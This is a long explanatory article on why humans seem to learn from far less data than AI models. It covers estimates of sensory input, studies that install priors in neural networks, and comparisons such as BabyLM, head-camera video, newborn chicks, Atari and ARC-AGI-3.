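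Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice with everything a self-driving system has learned from. But he says that no existing general-purpose algorithm could train for the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds and on videos and books, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. He thinks companies would have used such an algorithm if it existed, because that would be much easier than what they do now.

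The post he was answering agrees that some ideas are missing but suggests that size is also part of the problem, since a capable enough model might not fit on a car's computer. It gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. If that means two years of continuous driving, it would still be several hundred times as much practice as the teenager had.

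### Installing priors cheaply

If priors explain much of the gap, AI developers might be able to give models useful priors without training them on trillions of tokens. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried this with formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. One such language consists of AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on.

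The researchers began with a Bayesian model that considers simple rules more likely than complicated ones, and used it to generate thousands of languages. For each language, they copied a neural network, trained the copy on some strings and tested it on others. They then adjusted the original network's parameters so that the next copy would start from values that helped it learn better.

McCoy and Griffiths tested the result on 56 languages kept out of this process. An ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples as a Bayesian learner to do equally well. The network with the installed prior came close to the Bayesian learner, even though it had the same layout as the ordinary network and learned each new language by the same procedure. It took at most two and a half minutes per language, while the Bayesian learner took between one minute and seven days.

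The network could also handle real language, which was too complex for the Bayesian learner. After training on 8.5 million words of parents' speech to their children, it did better than an ordinary network on some aspects of English, including phrases nested inside similar phrases.

Well, Tarshish and colleagues argued in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (August 2026) that the method gives a network a good starting point rather than a true Bayesian prior. A Bayesian learner keeps weighing its prior against the data, while the network's starting point affects only where training begins. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training after 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues trained the network for longer, it began to memorise its training examples and did worse on new ones.

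They also found that the original test was too easy, because it covered only the 25 most common strings in each language. In one language, each string is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples, the network got a perfect score on the original test, but it could match the number of Bs to the number of As only up to 38. The Bayesian learner had found the rule and could match any number.

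A good starting point counts as a prior in the broad sense, and this one did save data. But the network still didn't learn the rule as well as the Bayesian learner did. It also had to train on thousands of other languages first, so the tenfold saving applies only to each new language after that.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, tried to prepare language models with data that contain no language, using patterns on a grid in which each cell changes according to its neighbours. Every sequence follows a different rule, so a model can predict the next step only by working out the rule from the earlier steps, which resembles learning from a prompt.

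After training on 164 million tokens of these patterns, models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters learned ordinary language up to 1.6 times as fast and predicted it up to 6% better. Those tokens amount to only about 2% of the 8 billion that the smallest model would train on by the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. Preparing the models with these patterns also worked better than preparing them with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text.

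*Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues, September 2026) first trained small language models on artificial grammars, cellular automata, piano music, protein sequences or random numbers, then on English, Dutch and Chinese. With the best initial training data, the models needed only about 60% as many tokens to predict text as well as models trained on natural language alone, even counting the tokens from the initial training.

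However, the prepared models did not reliably do better on tests of grammar and comprehension. English Wikipedia was better preparation than any of the other data, whereas Lee and colleagues had found that their patterns worked better than ordinary text. Veitsman and colleagues used different automata and smaller models, and either difference could explain the conflict.

In both studies, the priors reduced the language data needed by a factor of less than two, or about 0.2 orders of magnitude, while Patel's gap is nearly six orders of magnitude. These are early attempts with crude priors, and evolution had far longer to find better ones, but nobody has yet shown that an easily installed prior can close most of the gap.

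## How much data does a person take in?

Patel's 200 million tokens include only the words a person hears and reads by adulthood. People also take in data by seeing, touching and moving, and estimates of all that input range from a thousandth to 15 times the amount of text that leading AI models train on.

### Words heard and read

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that gives:

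2,000 words × 16 hours × 365 days × 18 years = 210 million words

(An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, so this is closer to 280 million tokens.)

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that children hear between about 100,000 words a month, if they hear little language, and about a million, if they are surrounded by talk. The lower figure is based on an analysis of many sets of recordings of North American babies.

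| Age | Little language | A lot of language |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 million words | 60 million words |
| 20, speech only | 30 million | 200 million |
| 20, including two or three books a week | – | 400 million |

The commonly cited figure of 100 million words by age 12 is towards the top of this range. The *LessWrong* post that Byrnes answered traces it to a 2017 study by Gilkerson and colleagues, who estimated that children under four hear a few million words a year from adults. At that rate, a child would hear tens of millions of words by age 12. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, round this up to 100 million.

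*AI Learning Efficiency* calculates that even a child who heard 100 words a minute for 12 hours every day, a rate it calls "ludicrously high", would have heard only 105 million words by age four.

Large open models train on about 15 trillion tokens (Llama 3.1) to 40 trillion (Llama 4 Scout), or roughly 11 to 30 trillion words. That is 28,000 to a million times as many words as a 20-year-old has taken in, depending on the model and the person. Frank estimated a smaller gap, of three to five orders of magnitude, because he compared people with models from 2020 and 2022 that trained on far less text.

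Children differ tenfold in how much language they hear, but Frank points out that a child who hears much less can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. So people don't seem to need anywhere near the highest of these word counts to reason about new tasks.

### LeCun's estimate of what a child sees

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that children actually take in more data than language models do, because they can see. He made the case in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* in March 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, sets out the calculation. Each eye sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres, and LeCun assumes that each fibre carries 10 bytes per second. By age four a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 5.8 × 10^7 seconds:

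2 × 10^6 fibres × 10 bytes/s × 5.8 × 10^7 s = 1.2 × 10^15 bytes

That is 1.2 petabytes, or 1,200 terabytes (TB). LeCun put the text used to train a large language model at 10^13 tokens of two bytes each, or 20 TB. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read that much, yet the four-year-old has received nearly 60 times as many bytes.

The *LessWrong* post that Byrnes answered corrects this estimate in three ways, most importantly by lowering the figure of 10 bytes, or 80 bits, per fibre. Koch and colleagues recorded from guinea-pig retinas in 2006 while showing them natural scenes, and estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits per second, or about 10 bits per second for each of its million fibres. Other animal experiments give similar rates. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* cites averages of 13 and 21 bits per second for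 two groups of guinea-pig cells, and *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* reports 7.5 in awake mice.

LeCun's figure is closer to the most a fibre could carry. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), a paper on how slowly people think and act, puts that maximum at about 100 bits per second, because a fibre can fire about 50 times per second in response to a strong stimulus and each spike carries about two bits.

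The post also counts the second eye as adding only 20%, since both eyes see nearly the same scene, and it uses a larger text corpus of 40 trillion tokens. By age 12, after about 2 × 10^8 waking seconds, a child has received:

1.2 × 10^7 bits/s × 2 × 10^8 s = 2.4 × 10^15 bits, or 300 TB

The text takes up 80 TB at 16 bits per token, so the child's visual input is about four times as large. But the 16 bits measure storage space, while the retinal figure measures information. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, which is about four bits per token, or 20 TB for the whole corpus. The fairer ratio is therefore 15. With LeCun's original assumptions, the ratio at age 12 would have been 170.

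LeCun now uses a lower figure. In a 2026 talk, reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he put a four-year-old's visual input at about 10^14 bytes (100 TB), roughly the same as all the text on the internet. The corrected method gives 86 TB at that age.

Byrnes objects that these comparisons count what the child sees but leave out the images that leading models train on. Including those images would lower the ratio, though he doesn't estimate by how much.

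### Bits and tokens

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel gives a very different total. He says a person's full sensory input by adulthood is probably tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, about a thousandth of what a leading model trains on. He doesn't explain how he got this figure. A total of 100 billion tokens over 18 years would be about 260 per waking second.

The two estimates differ mainly because visual tokens and text tokens are different sizes. AI models that process images typically cut each one into small squares and turn each square into a token. A 16-by-16-pixel square with 24 bits of colour per pixel starts out as 6,144 bits. A text token carries about four bits of information.

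When a child looks around a room for one second, the optic nerves carry about 12 million bits, as much information as three million tokens of text. By Patel's method, the same second counts as a few hundred tokens. The child can therefore appear to take in more data than the model if we count bits, but far less if we count tokens.

The *LessWrong* post that Byrnes answered confuses bits with tokens. It says a child's sensory input, counted in the tokens a multimodal model would use (one that handles images and sound as well as text), probably matches or exceeds a leading model's training text. But the calculation it relies on is in bits. To match 40 trillion tokens by age 12, the child would have to take in 200,000 tokens every waking second, or 400 pictures a second at 500 tokens each.

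Neither bits nor tokens are obviously the right unit, because bits at the retina include much that the brain discards, and the number of tokens depends on how finely an engineer divides the image. The total also depends on where in the visual system we measure it. The table compares the totals at several points with the 1.6 × 10^14 bits of information in 40 trillion tokens of text.

| Where the information is measured | Bits per second | Bits by age 12 | Compared with the text |
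|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-sensing cells of one eye | 1.6 × 10^9 | 3 × 10^17 | 2,000 times as much |
| One optic nerve, maximum | 10^8 | 2 × 10^16 | 125 times as much |
| Both optic nerves, natural scenes | 1.2 × 10^7 | 2.4 × 10^15 | 15 times as much |
| Input layer of the visual cortex | 10^4 | 2 × 10^12 | 1/80 as much |
| Behaviour | 10 | 2 × 10^9 | 1/80,000 as much |

The cortex figure is a rough estimate from *The restless brain*, a paper on the brain's background activity. The same paper puts the flow of data out of the retina at only 10^6 bits per second, a tenth of Koch and colleagues' figure.

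### Why most of what we see teaches us little

Even the corrected 300 TB overstates how much there is to learn from, because one moment of vision is nearly the same as the next. A child who watches a ball roll across the floor for ten seconds receives about 120 million bits, but describing the ball, its path and its speed would take perhaps a hundred bits. The retina removes some repetition before the signal reaches the optic nerve, but not the repetition of seeing the same kitchen every morning.

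Some visual detail is useless for the opposite reason: nobody could predict it. LeCun says in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that a system can't predict a video pixel by pixel because so many of the details aren't in what it has already seen. The exact pattern of a carpet in the next room, for example, contains many bits, but a child who learned them all would be no better at understanding other rooms.

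According to Le, LeCun considers the repetition an advantage because self-supervised learning needs redundancy. In this kind of learning, a system learns by predicting one part of its data from another, which is only possible if the parts are related. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* adds that text is highly redundant too, since people keep writing about the same few subjects. It would therefore be unfair to discount only the child's data. But the byte count is still a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because a thousand similar examples of falling objects don't contain a thousand times as much to learn as one.

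Lex Fridman objected, when he interviewed LeCun on his podcast, that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may teach more than a byte of vision. The rule that every unsupported object falls, for example, fits in a sentence of under 50 characters. LeCun says most babies learn this rule between the ages of six and ten months. In those four months, a baby's optic nerves carry about 7 TB. But the sentence is only useful to someone who already knows what objects and falling are, and LeCun doubts that text alone can teach that.

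### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister argue that people use very little of what their senses deliver. They measure behaviour by how many possible actions a person chooses among and how quickly. An expert typist types two words per second, which is 10 bits per second at five characters per word and one bit per character. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second, and one who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in about five bits per second. The highest rates in their survey, for reading and recognising objects, are 30 to 50 bits per second.

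By contrast, the colour-sensing cells in one eye can transmit more than 10^9 bits per second. Zheng and Meister say the ratio, about 100 million, may be "the largest unexplained number in brain science".

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected that the estimate of 10 bits per second left out most of what the nervous system controls. In The New York Times (2024), Sauerbrei gave the examples of standing, walking and recovering from a stumble. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei considered the findings "airtight" for conscious tasks but thought that including unconscious ones could give much higher rates. Sauerbrei and J. Andrew Pruszynski published a reply, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, in 2025. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain implants, likewise treats the 10 bits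 as only the information that changes the outcome of a task. It argues that much of the complexity of behaviour lies in the body, in lower-level control and in feedback from the senses.

Zheng and Meister anticipated part of this objection. They say nobody has convincingly explained how large amounts of information could shape the brain without passing through perception. They cite experiments in which kittens raised among vertical stripes saw line orientations spanning about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. The kittens' visual cortex partly rewired itself to match. Even if the kittens learned the new range perfectly, they gained only log2(180/40), or about two bits.

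But that calculation measures what the kittens learned, and we want to know how much they had to see to learn it. The same problem arises with the 10 bits per second. When an image-recognition network sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, each answer carries about 10 bits, but the network's training data also includes the pixels, which it needs in order to learn how to choose the category. A person's behavioural rate is therefore not a measure of their training data, even if Zheng and Meister are right about the rate.

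### How much people retain

The figure of 10 bits per second is more useful for estimating how much a person could remember. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who absorbed information at that rate day and night for 100 years would accumulate about 3 × 10^10 bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. Carlsmith's example, which assumed a faster rate, gave 10 gigabytes. A child who retained 10 bits for every waking second would have 0.25 gigabytes by age 12, or about one bit for every 1.2 million the optic nerves had carried.

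They intend this as a generous upper limit, since nobody learns at a memory champion's pace all day, and champions have to remember the cards for minutes rather than years. They estimate that the brain's synapses could hold about 10,000 times that amount. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, accepts their figures and notes that so much spare capacity leaves room for massive redundancy.

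The limit's accuracy depends, though, on the figure of 10 bits per second, which covers what people can deliberately perceive and report, such as the order of a pack of cards. The figure may miss the adjustments that make someone better at balancing or at recognising a voice, which people find hard to put into words and memory contests don't test.

### People who can't see or hear

Blind people provide the best natural test of whether this sensory data matters. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* cites capacities of 4.3 million bits per second for vision and 8,000 to 10,000 for hearing. On those figures, a person blind from birth misses 99.8% of the input from the eyes and ears. Twelve years of hearing at 10,000 bits per second is 2 × 10^12 bits, about 1/80 of the information in a leading model's text.

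Yet blind people are as intelligent as anyone else. Patel concludes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that "billions of sensory tokens" aren't what makes people smart. Byrnes makes the same argument about blind and deafblind people, and says any chart that compares sighted people's sensory data with AI training data should include both groups.

Neither cites research, but studies of blind children support the main point. In the 1980s, the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman found that a blind three-year-old had learned sensible meanings even for words such as "look", which she took to mean exploring with her hands. When they asked her to look up, she raised her hands, while blindfolded sighted children raised their heads. But blind toddlers' vocabularies tend to lag some months behind those of sighted children, so vision may make early word learning faster.

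The argument depends on how much information the other senses supply. Byrnes thinks, without having checked, that vision makes up more than 99% of sensory input. According to a guess in the post he was answering, hearing, touch, balance and the sense of limb position might together supply as much as vision. If that guess is right, a blind child still receives around 10^15 bits by age 12, several times the information in the text corpus. Byrnes acknowledges that people disagree about how to do this calculation.

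A blind child can also pick things up, drop them, walk into them and ask about them. A language model trained only on text can't do any of this. Helen Keller could see and hear until she became deafblind at 19 months old. From the age of six she had a devoted teacher, Anne Sullivan, who spelled words into her hand, and she went on to graduate from college. Her life shows that a person can learn with very little sight and hearing if touch and good teaching are available, but it doesn't show that a person could learn from words alone.

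Patel also argues that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and still develop full general intelligence. Many probably do, but a deaf child whose parents sign fluently may receive as much language as a hearing child. Deaf children without a language they can perceive in their early years often have lasting difficulties with grammar. So a fairly small amount of language, received early enough, may matter more than a huge amount of sensory data.

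The evidence from blindness counts strongly against LeCun's use of visual bandwidth to explain human intelligence. Sighted people could still learn important things from what they see. They and blind people may acquire the same ideas about objects and space from different senses, each of which supplies more than enough information.

### Choosing what to learn from

People also influence which data they get. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun describes how eight-month-olds in high chairs throw one toy after another on the floor and watch it fall. A helium balloon fascinates them because they have just learned that objects fall, and it doesn't. He describes curiosity as taking the actions whose results you are least sure of, then correcting your beliefs if you were wrong.

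Choosing which experiments to try can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. Suppose a child wants to find out how far a block can stick out over the edge of a table before it falls, to within a thousandth of the block's length. If the child always tests the middle of the remaining range, each try halves that range, so ten tries are enough, because 2^10 is just over 1,000. A learner who can only watch blocks placed at random needs to see a thousand or more, since most of them are far from the tipping point.

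Other people help with this. Frank notes that much of the language children hear comes from conversations with adults who simplify what they say. A child who calls a cow a dog may hear the right word immediately. During pretraining, a language model gets whatever passage comes next, regardless of what it has already learned. A commenter in the discussion with Byrnes thinks this difference is important because people can look for the information they lack and get feedback on their mistakes.

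By contrast, the post they were discussing argues that carefully ordered lessons probably don't explain much, since children learn most things without them and adults become fluent faster by immersion than in a classroom. But letting learners choose what to learn is different from teaching in a fixed order that may suit an average child. When a child asks a question, it is about something that particular child doesn't know.

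Nobody has measured how much choosing their own data reduces the amount people need across everything they learn. In the block example, it reduces the data needed by a factor of about 100, or two of the nearly six orders of magnitude in Patel's gap. The reduction would be smaller for facts that don't follow from one another, such as the names of a hundred classmates, because a learner has to hear each name at least once. AI models also get feedback on their own mistakes when they practise problems with checkable answers, so that advantage isn't unique to people.

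## What do machines learn from the same data as a child or an animal?

Researchers can give a machine roughly the same data as a child, an animal or a human player and compare what each has learned. This is a more direct test than counting lifetime data, which can't show whether people learn more than machines from each word or picture. If the machine does worse, it may lack a useful prior, have too few parameters or use a weaker learning algorithm.

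### Language models trained on a child's number of words

BabyLM is a competition, held every year since 2023, for language models trained on roughly as many words as a child encounters. Entrants train a model on at most 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. The organisers supply a mixture of speech to children, other conversations, film subtitles, children's stories and simple Wikipedia articles, but entrants can choose their own text.

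Under a new rule described in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), a model can go through its full allowance of text at most about ten times, so it processes up to a billion words in the larger track. The rules don't limit the number of FLOP (*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, 2026).

The main test of grammar, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares the best models with people.

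| Learner | Words of training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, an older design | 100 million | 75% |
| GPT-BERT, winner of the 2024 round | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| One adult | – | Just under 90% |
| Several adults' combined judgement | – | 96% |

On this test, the gap between the model and a child is far smaller than the nearly million-fold gap in Patel's estimate. Training on ten times as many words added five points to GPT-BERT's score, and if the trend continued, the model would match a typical adult at around 500 million words. Bazin and colleagues cite research suggesting that children process grammar much as adults do by age five, after hearing about 50 million words. By that rough calculation, the model needs ten times as much language as a child. Some 2025 entries scored close to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on trillions of words.

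Other tests show a larger gap, and more text doesn't always narrow it. To turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. Moving the first gives "Is the boy who smiling is happy?", a mistake children hardly ever make. GPT-2 models scored barely above chance on forming questions, whether trained on 10 million words or 50 million.

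Simple questions such as "Is the boy happy?" fit both rules, so the text may contain little evidence about which one is right. Children must get their preference from somewhere else. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that it comes from an innate prior for grammar, but understanding what the sentence means might also help.

Models trained on so few words also know little about the world. Guessing scores 50% on EWoK, a test of common sense. The model in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) had the highest EWoK score in the 100-million-word track that September, at 59.5%. Charpentier and colleagues found that the 2025 entries did worse than both people and the large Llama model on a broader set of language tasks.

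These small models also lack large models' ability to learn quickly from a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues considered testing them with instructions in the prompt but found that they couldn't reliably learn that way. Earlier research suggests that the mechanism for this kind of learning develops only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or 20 to 40 times the larger BabyLM allowance.

The 2026 round added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). Its early entries did not improve on GPT-BERT's score of 86% on BLiMP, a test of basic grammar. According to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), the best English BLiMP score on the leaderboard in early May was 80.75%.

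### Lesson order, images and feedback

The most popular approach in 2025 was a curriculum, which puts the training text in a deliberate order. Orders designed by people, such as short sentences before long ones, didn't consistently help. Using the model's own predictions to choose the text worked better, for instance by selecting passages the model predicted poorly. A curriculum described in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* slightly lowered one model's BLiMP score but raised its score on a supplement to the test by 8.5 points.

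Images haven't helped with language so far. The 2025 BabyLM image track had only one entry, which averaged 49.0 on the language tasks. The organisers' models scored 54.7 and 55.8 when trained with images, and up to 63.0 when trained on text alone. A paper in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* also found that models trained with images do worse on language-only tests. But half the words in the image track came from material paired with photographs, and a captioned photograph is a poor substitute for handling an object while someone talks about it. For 2026, BabyLM merged the image track into the main ones.

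Feedback looks more promising. In one 2025 entry, a Llama model scored stories written by a smaller model for readability, coherence and creativity. With less than a million tokens of this practice, the small model improved about as much at storytelling and tracking objects as a model trained on 100 million tokens. However, its average on the language tasks was only 0.3 points above the organisers' comparable model. The Llama model had also been trained on trillions of words, and its scores passed on some of what it had learned from them.

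The BabyLM challenge matches the number of words a child hears but not much else. Children can see, act and ask questions, while the models train on the same text ten times. Some of that text is also unlike what children hear. A third of the training data for GPT-BERT's winning entry came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a much larger AI model.

Bazin and colleagues found no consistent difference between models trained on speech to children and models trained on text such as Wikipedia. They take this as a sign that models and infants learn differently. But they also mention a case that weakens this argument. Among the Tsimane people of Bolivia, adults rarely speak directly to young children, who still learn to talk. Wilcox et al. (2025), who include the BabyLM organisers, conclude that models can learn robust rules of language from a human amount of text, though not yet in a humanlike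 way.

### A child's view through a head camera

For *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a neural network on 61 hours of video and sound from a head camera worn by one child between the ages of six and 25 months. The recordings covered about 1% of the child's waking hours in that period. The network learned to match each frame with the words spoken at that moment.

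Vong and colleagues then gave the network a word, such as "ball", and four frames from the child's videos. It chose the right frame about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images, scored about 67%. When the pictures showed unfamiliar examples of the objects on a plain background, the network trained on the child's videos scored only about 35%.

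A 2025 follow-up by Vong and Lake used over 500 hours of recordings from three children. Networks trained on each child's recordings again learned to connect words with objects, though what they learned varied from child to child. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), which sets out tests for models trained on this kind of video, says questions remain about how robust and general such learning is.

Networks can also learn a good deal from the pictures alone. For *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2023), Orhan and Lake trained networks on 200 hours of unlabelled video from one child. On tasks such as recognising objects, the best networks reached about 70% of the performance of a strong model trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million photographs.

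The number of pictures probably didn't cause the shortfall, since 200 hours of video at two frames per second would give 1.4 million. But the child saw the same few rooms and toys over and over, while ImageNet's photographs show a thousand kinds of object in many different places.

The largest collection of this kind, BabyView, now has 863 hours of video from 31 children. Models trained on an earlier release did better with more video, but still did worse than models trained on curated data, especially at vision. Combined across all the children, the video amounts to only about ten weeks of one child's waking life.

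A child's view can be better than an adult's for learning the names of toys. *A Computational Model of Early Word Learning* (2020) trained the same network on views from cameras worn by infants and by their parents. After 200 moments in which someone named a toy, the network scored 16.1% when trained on the infants' view and 8.3% when trained on the parents'. One likely reason is that infants hold toys close to their faces, so one object fills much of the picture.

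Outside play sessions, people seldom name an object while it is clearly in a child's view. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) found that this happens less often than captions match pictures in AI training data. Children may make up for this by following a speaker's gaze or remembering what was there a moment ago, which a network that matches single frames with words can't do.

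These networks' successes show that a network with no built-in knowledge of objects or words can learn something about both from a small sample of one child's life. Their mistakes don't prove that the learning algorithm is weak, because the networks received far less data than the child.

### Newborn chicks and networks in the same visual world

Researchers can match the data much more closely with chicks. As *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) explains, a chick can walk on its first day and needs no parental care, so an experimenter can control everything it sees from birth.

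The psychologist Justin Wood hatched chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a chamber with screens on the walls. For the first week, the only object a chick saw was a virtual one turning back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks become attached to the first thing they see, so Wood could then test recognition by showing that object on one screen and a new one on another and recording which the chick approached. The chicks recognised their object from angles they had never seen. This is hard to do by comparing images point by point, because two views of one object can differ more than views of two different objects.

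Wood and his colleagues then gave neural networks the same experience. They built a copy of the chamber in a video-game engine and recorded what a simulated chick saw as it moved around. For *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2021), they trained ordinary image-recognition networks on the recordings, without labels. For *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023), they used vision transformers, which have fewer built-in assumptions about images. The transformers learned by treating pictures that were close together in time as views of the same thing. They were trained on 80,000 pictures for each version of the chamber, a little over two hours of viewing at ten pictures per second.

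Both kinds of network learned to recognise the object from new angles, as the chicks had. Chicks also seem to use timing. In experiments that Justin and Samantha Wood published in 2016, chicks raised with a slowly moving object recognised it better than chicks raised with a fast-moving one.

The match still isn't perfect. The 2021 networks went through their pictures 500 times. To find out what a network had learned, the researchers also had to train a simple classifier on labelled pictures, whereas a chick walks towards the object it knows. And because the test came at the end, it doesn't show which learner was faster; a chick might need only a small part of its first week.

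### Two hours of Atari

The game experiments of Dubey and Tsividis compared people with programs that needed up to millions of moves. Newer programs need much less practice. The Atari 100k test gives a program 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games, or just under two hours of play per game. The human comparison scores come from a tester who had also practised each game for about two hours. Scores are normalised so that random play is 0 and the tester's score is 1.

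| Program | Practice per game | Mean score | Median score | Games above the human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 930 hours | 2.20 | 0.96 | – |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 2 hours | 1.90 | 1.16 | 14 of 26 |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | 2 hours | 2.43 | 1.29 | 15 of 26 |

The first two rows come from *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), and *EfficientZero V2* (2024) describes the third program.

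The mean makes the programs look better than they are on most games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the 2021 program scored 414 points and the tester about 30. That is 14 on the normalised scale, which accounts for more than a quarter of the program's mean. In Private Eye, where a detective has to search a city for clues and return stolen items, the tester scored nearly 70,000 points and the program about 100. Points come too rarely there for trial and error to work well.

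Comparing EfficientZero with DQN shows how much a better algorithm can reduce the play needed to learn a game. Both start with random parameters and play the same games, but EfficientZero reaches a similar mean score with 1/500 as much play. It learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan. It also does far more computation for each frame of play.

The comparison with people is less clear. EfficientZero's success on 14 games is impressive because, unlike the human tester, it didn't already know what balls, ladders and enemies were. But it can also act 15 times per second without getting tired, so some of its advantage in Breakout probably comes from quick reactions rather than quick learning.

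### Unfamiliar games that count every action

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of 135 puzzle games. Each game waits for the player to move, so quick reactions don't help. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, without instructions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, says that the games assume only basic knowledge, such as the idea of an object, and that people can solve all of them.

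*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores each level by dividing the number of actions a good first-time human player needed by the number the AI needed, then squaring the result. If the person took 10 actions and the AI took 100, the AI scores 1%. A low overall score can therefore mean that a model failed most levels or that it solved them with far more actions than the person needed.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the leading models scored close to zero, with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.2% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to figures reposted on Elektrine. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 99.9%. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

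The results depend heavily on the software that connects the model to the game. The standard version carries forward only the notes the model writes. Another version, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories.

| Model | Standard version | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
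| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for the last two models are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, which also gives the highest standard score, 81.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

This difference had already caused an argument in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. According to The Decoder, the official software deleted the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its reasoning. ARC Prize replied that it needs one standard method to compare companies fairly. But the adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, since people remember why they made their last move.

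Some of the early failures may have had more to do with seeing than with learning. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games as text. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five, and people no longer needed fewer steps than the model. Some of the puzzles depend on space, so the text versions weren't identical to the originals and may also have been easier.

In ARC-AGI-3, a pretrained model and an adult get the same new experience, and what each learned earlier counts as a prior. In this comparison, the best models now need no more new data than people do, but they use a lot of computation. Astra scored 99.9% at a cost of about $19,000 for 55 games, or $340 per game.

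ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show how the models improved so quickly. Companies may have trained them on similar puzzles, which would give them a better prior for this kind of game without making them better learners in general. ARC Prize keeps most of the games secret, but anyone can still make new ones in the same style.

### Prior, model size or learning algorithm?

Each of these experiments can separate some of the possible explanations but not others.

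| Experiment | What it can isolate | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| BabyLM | The effect of the algorithm, when two designs train on the same text | Children's innate priors from their other senses and their conversations |
| Head cameras | The effect of the data, when one network trains on several sources | A weaker algorithm from a shortage of video |
| Chicks | Whether this kind of recognition needs built-in knowledge of objects | How quickly chicks and networks learn |
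| Atari | The effect of the algorithm, when two programs both start from nothing | People's priors from their way of learning |
| ARC-AGI-3 | The effect of remembering earlier reasoning | Pretraining, model size and algorithm |

Machines tend to catch up when the answer appears many times in the data. Almost every sentence contains evidence about which verb goes with which noun, a turning object provides thousands of views, and Breakout awards points every few seconds. The gap remains when the evidence is rare or ambiguous, or when the learner has to explore to find it.

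A missing prior is the most likely explanation for the mistakes with questions. Two rules fit the text, and children reliably choose one of them, but training the models on five times as much text didn't lead them to the same rule. Private Eye is harder to interpret. People have a prior that detectives look for clues, but a program with a better method of exploring might find the clues without it.

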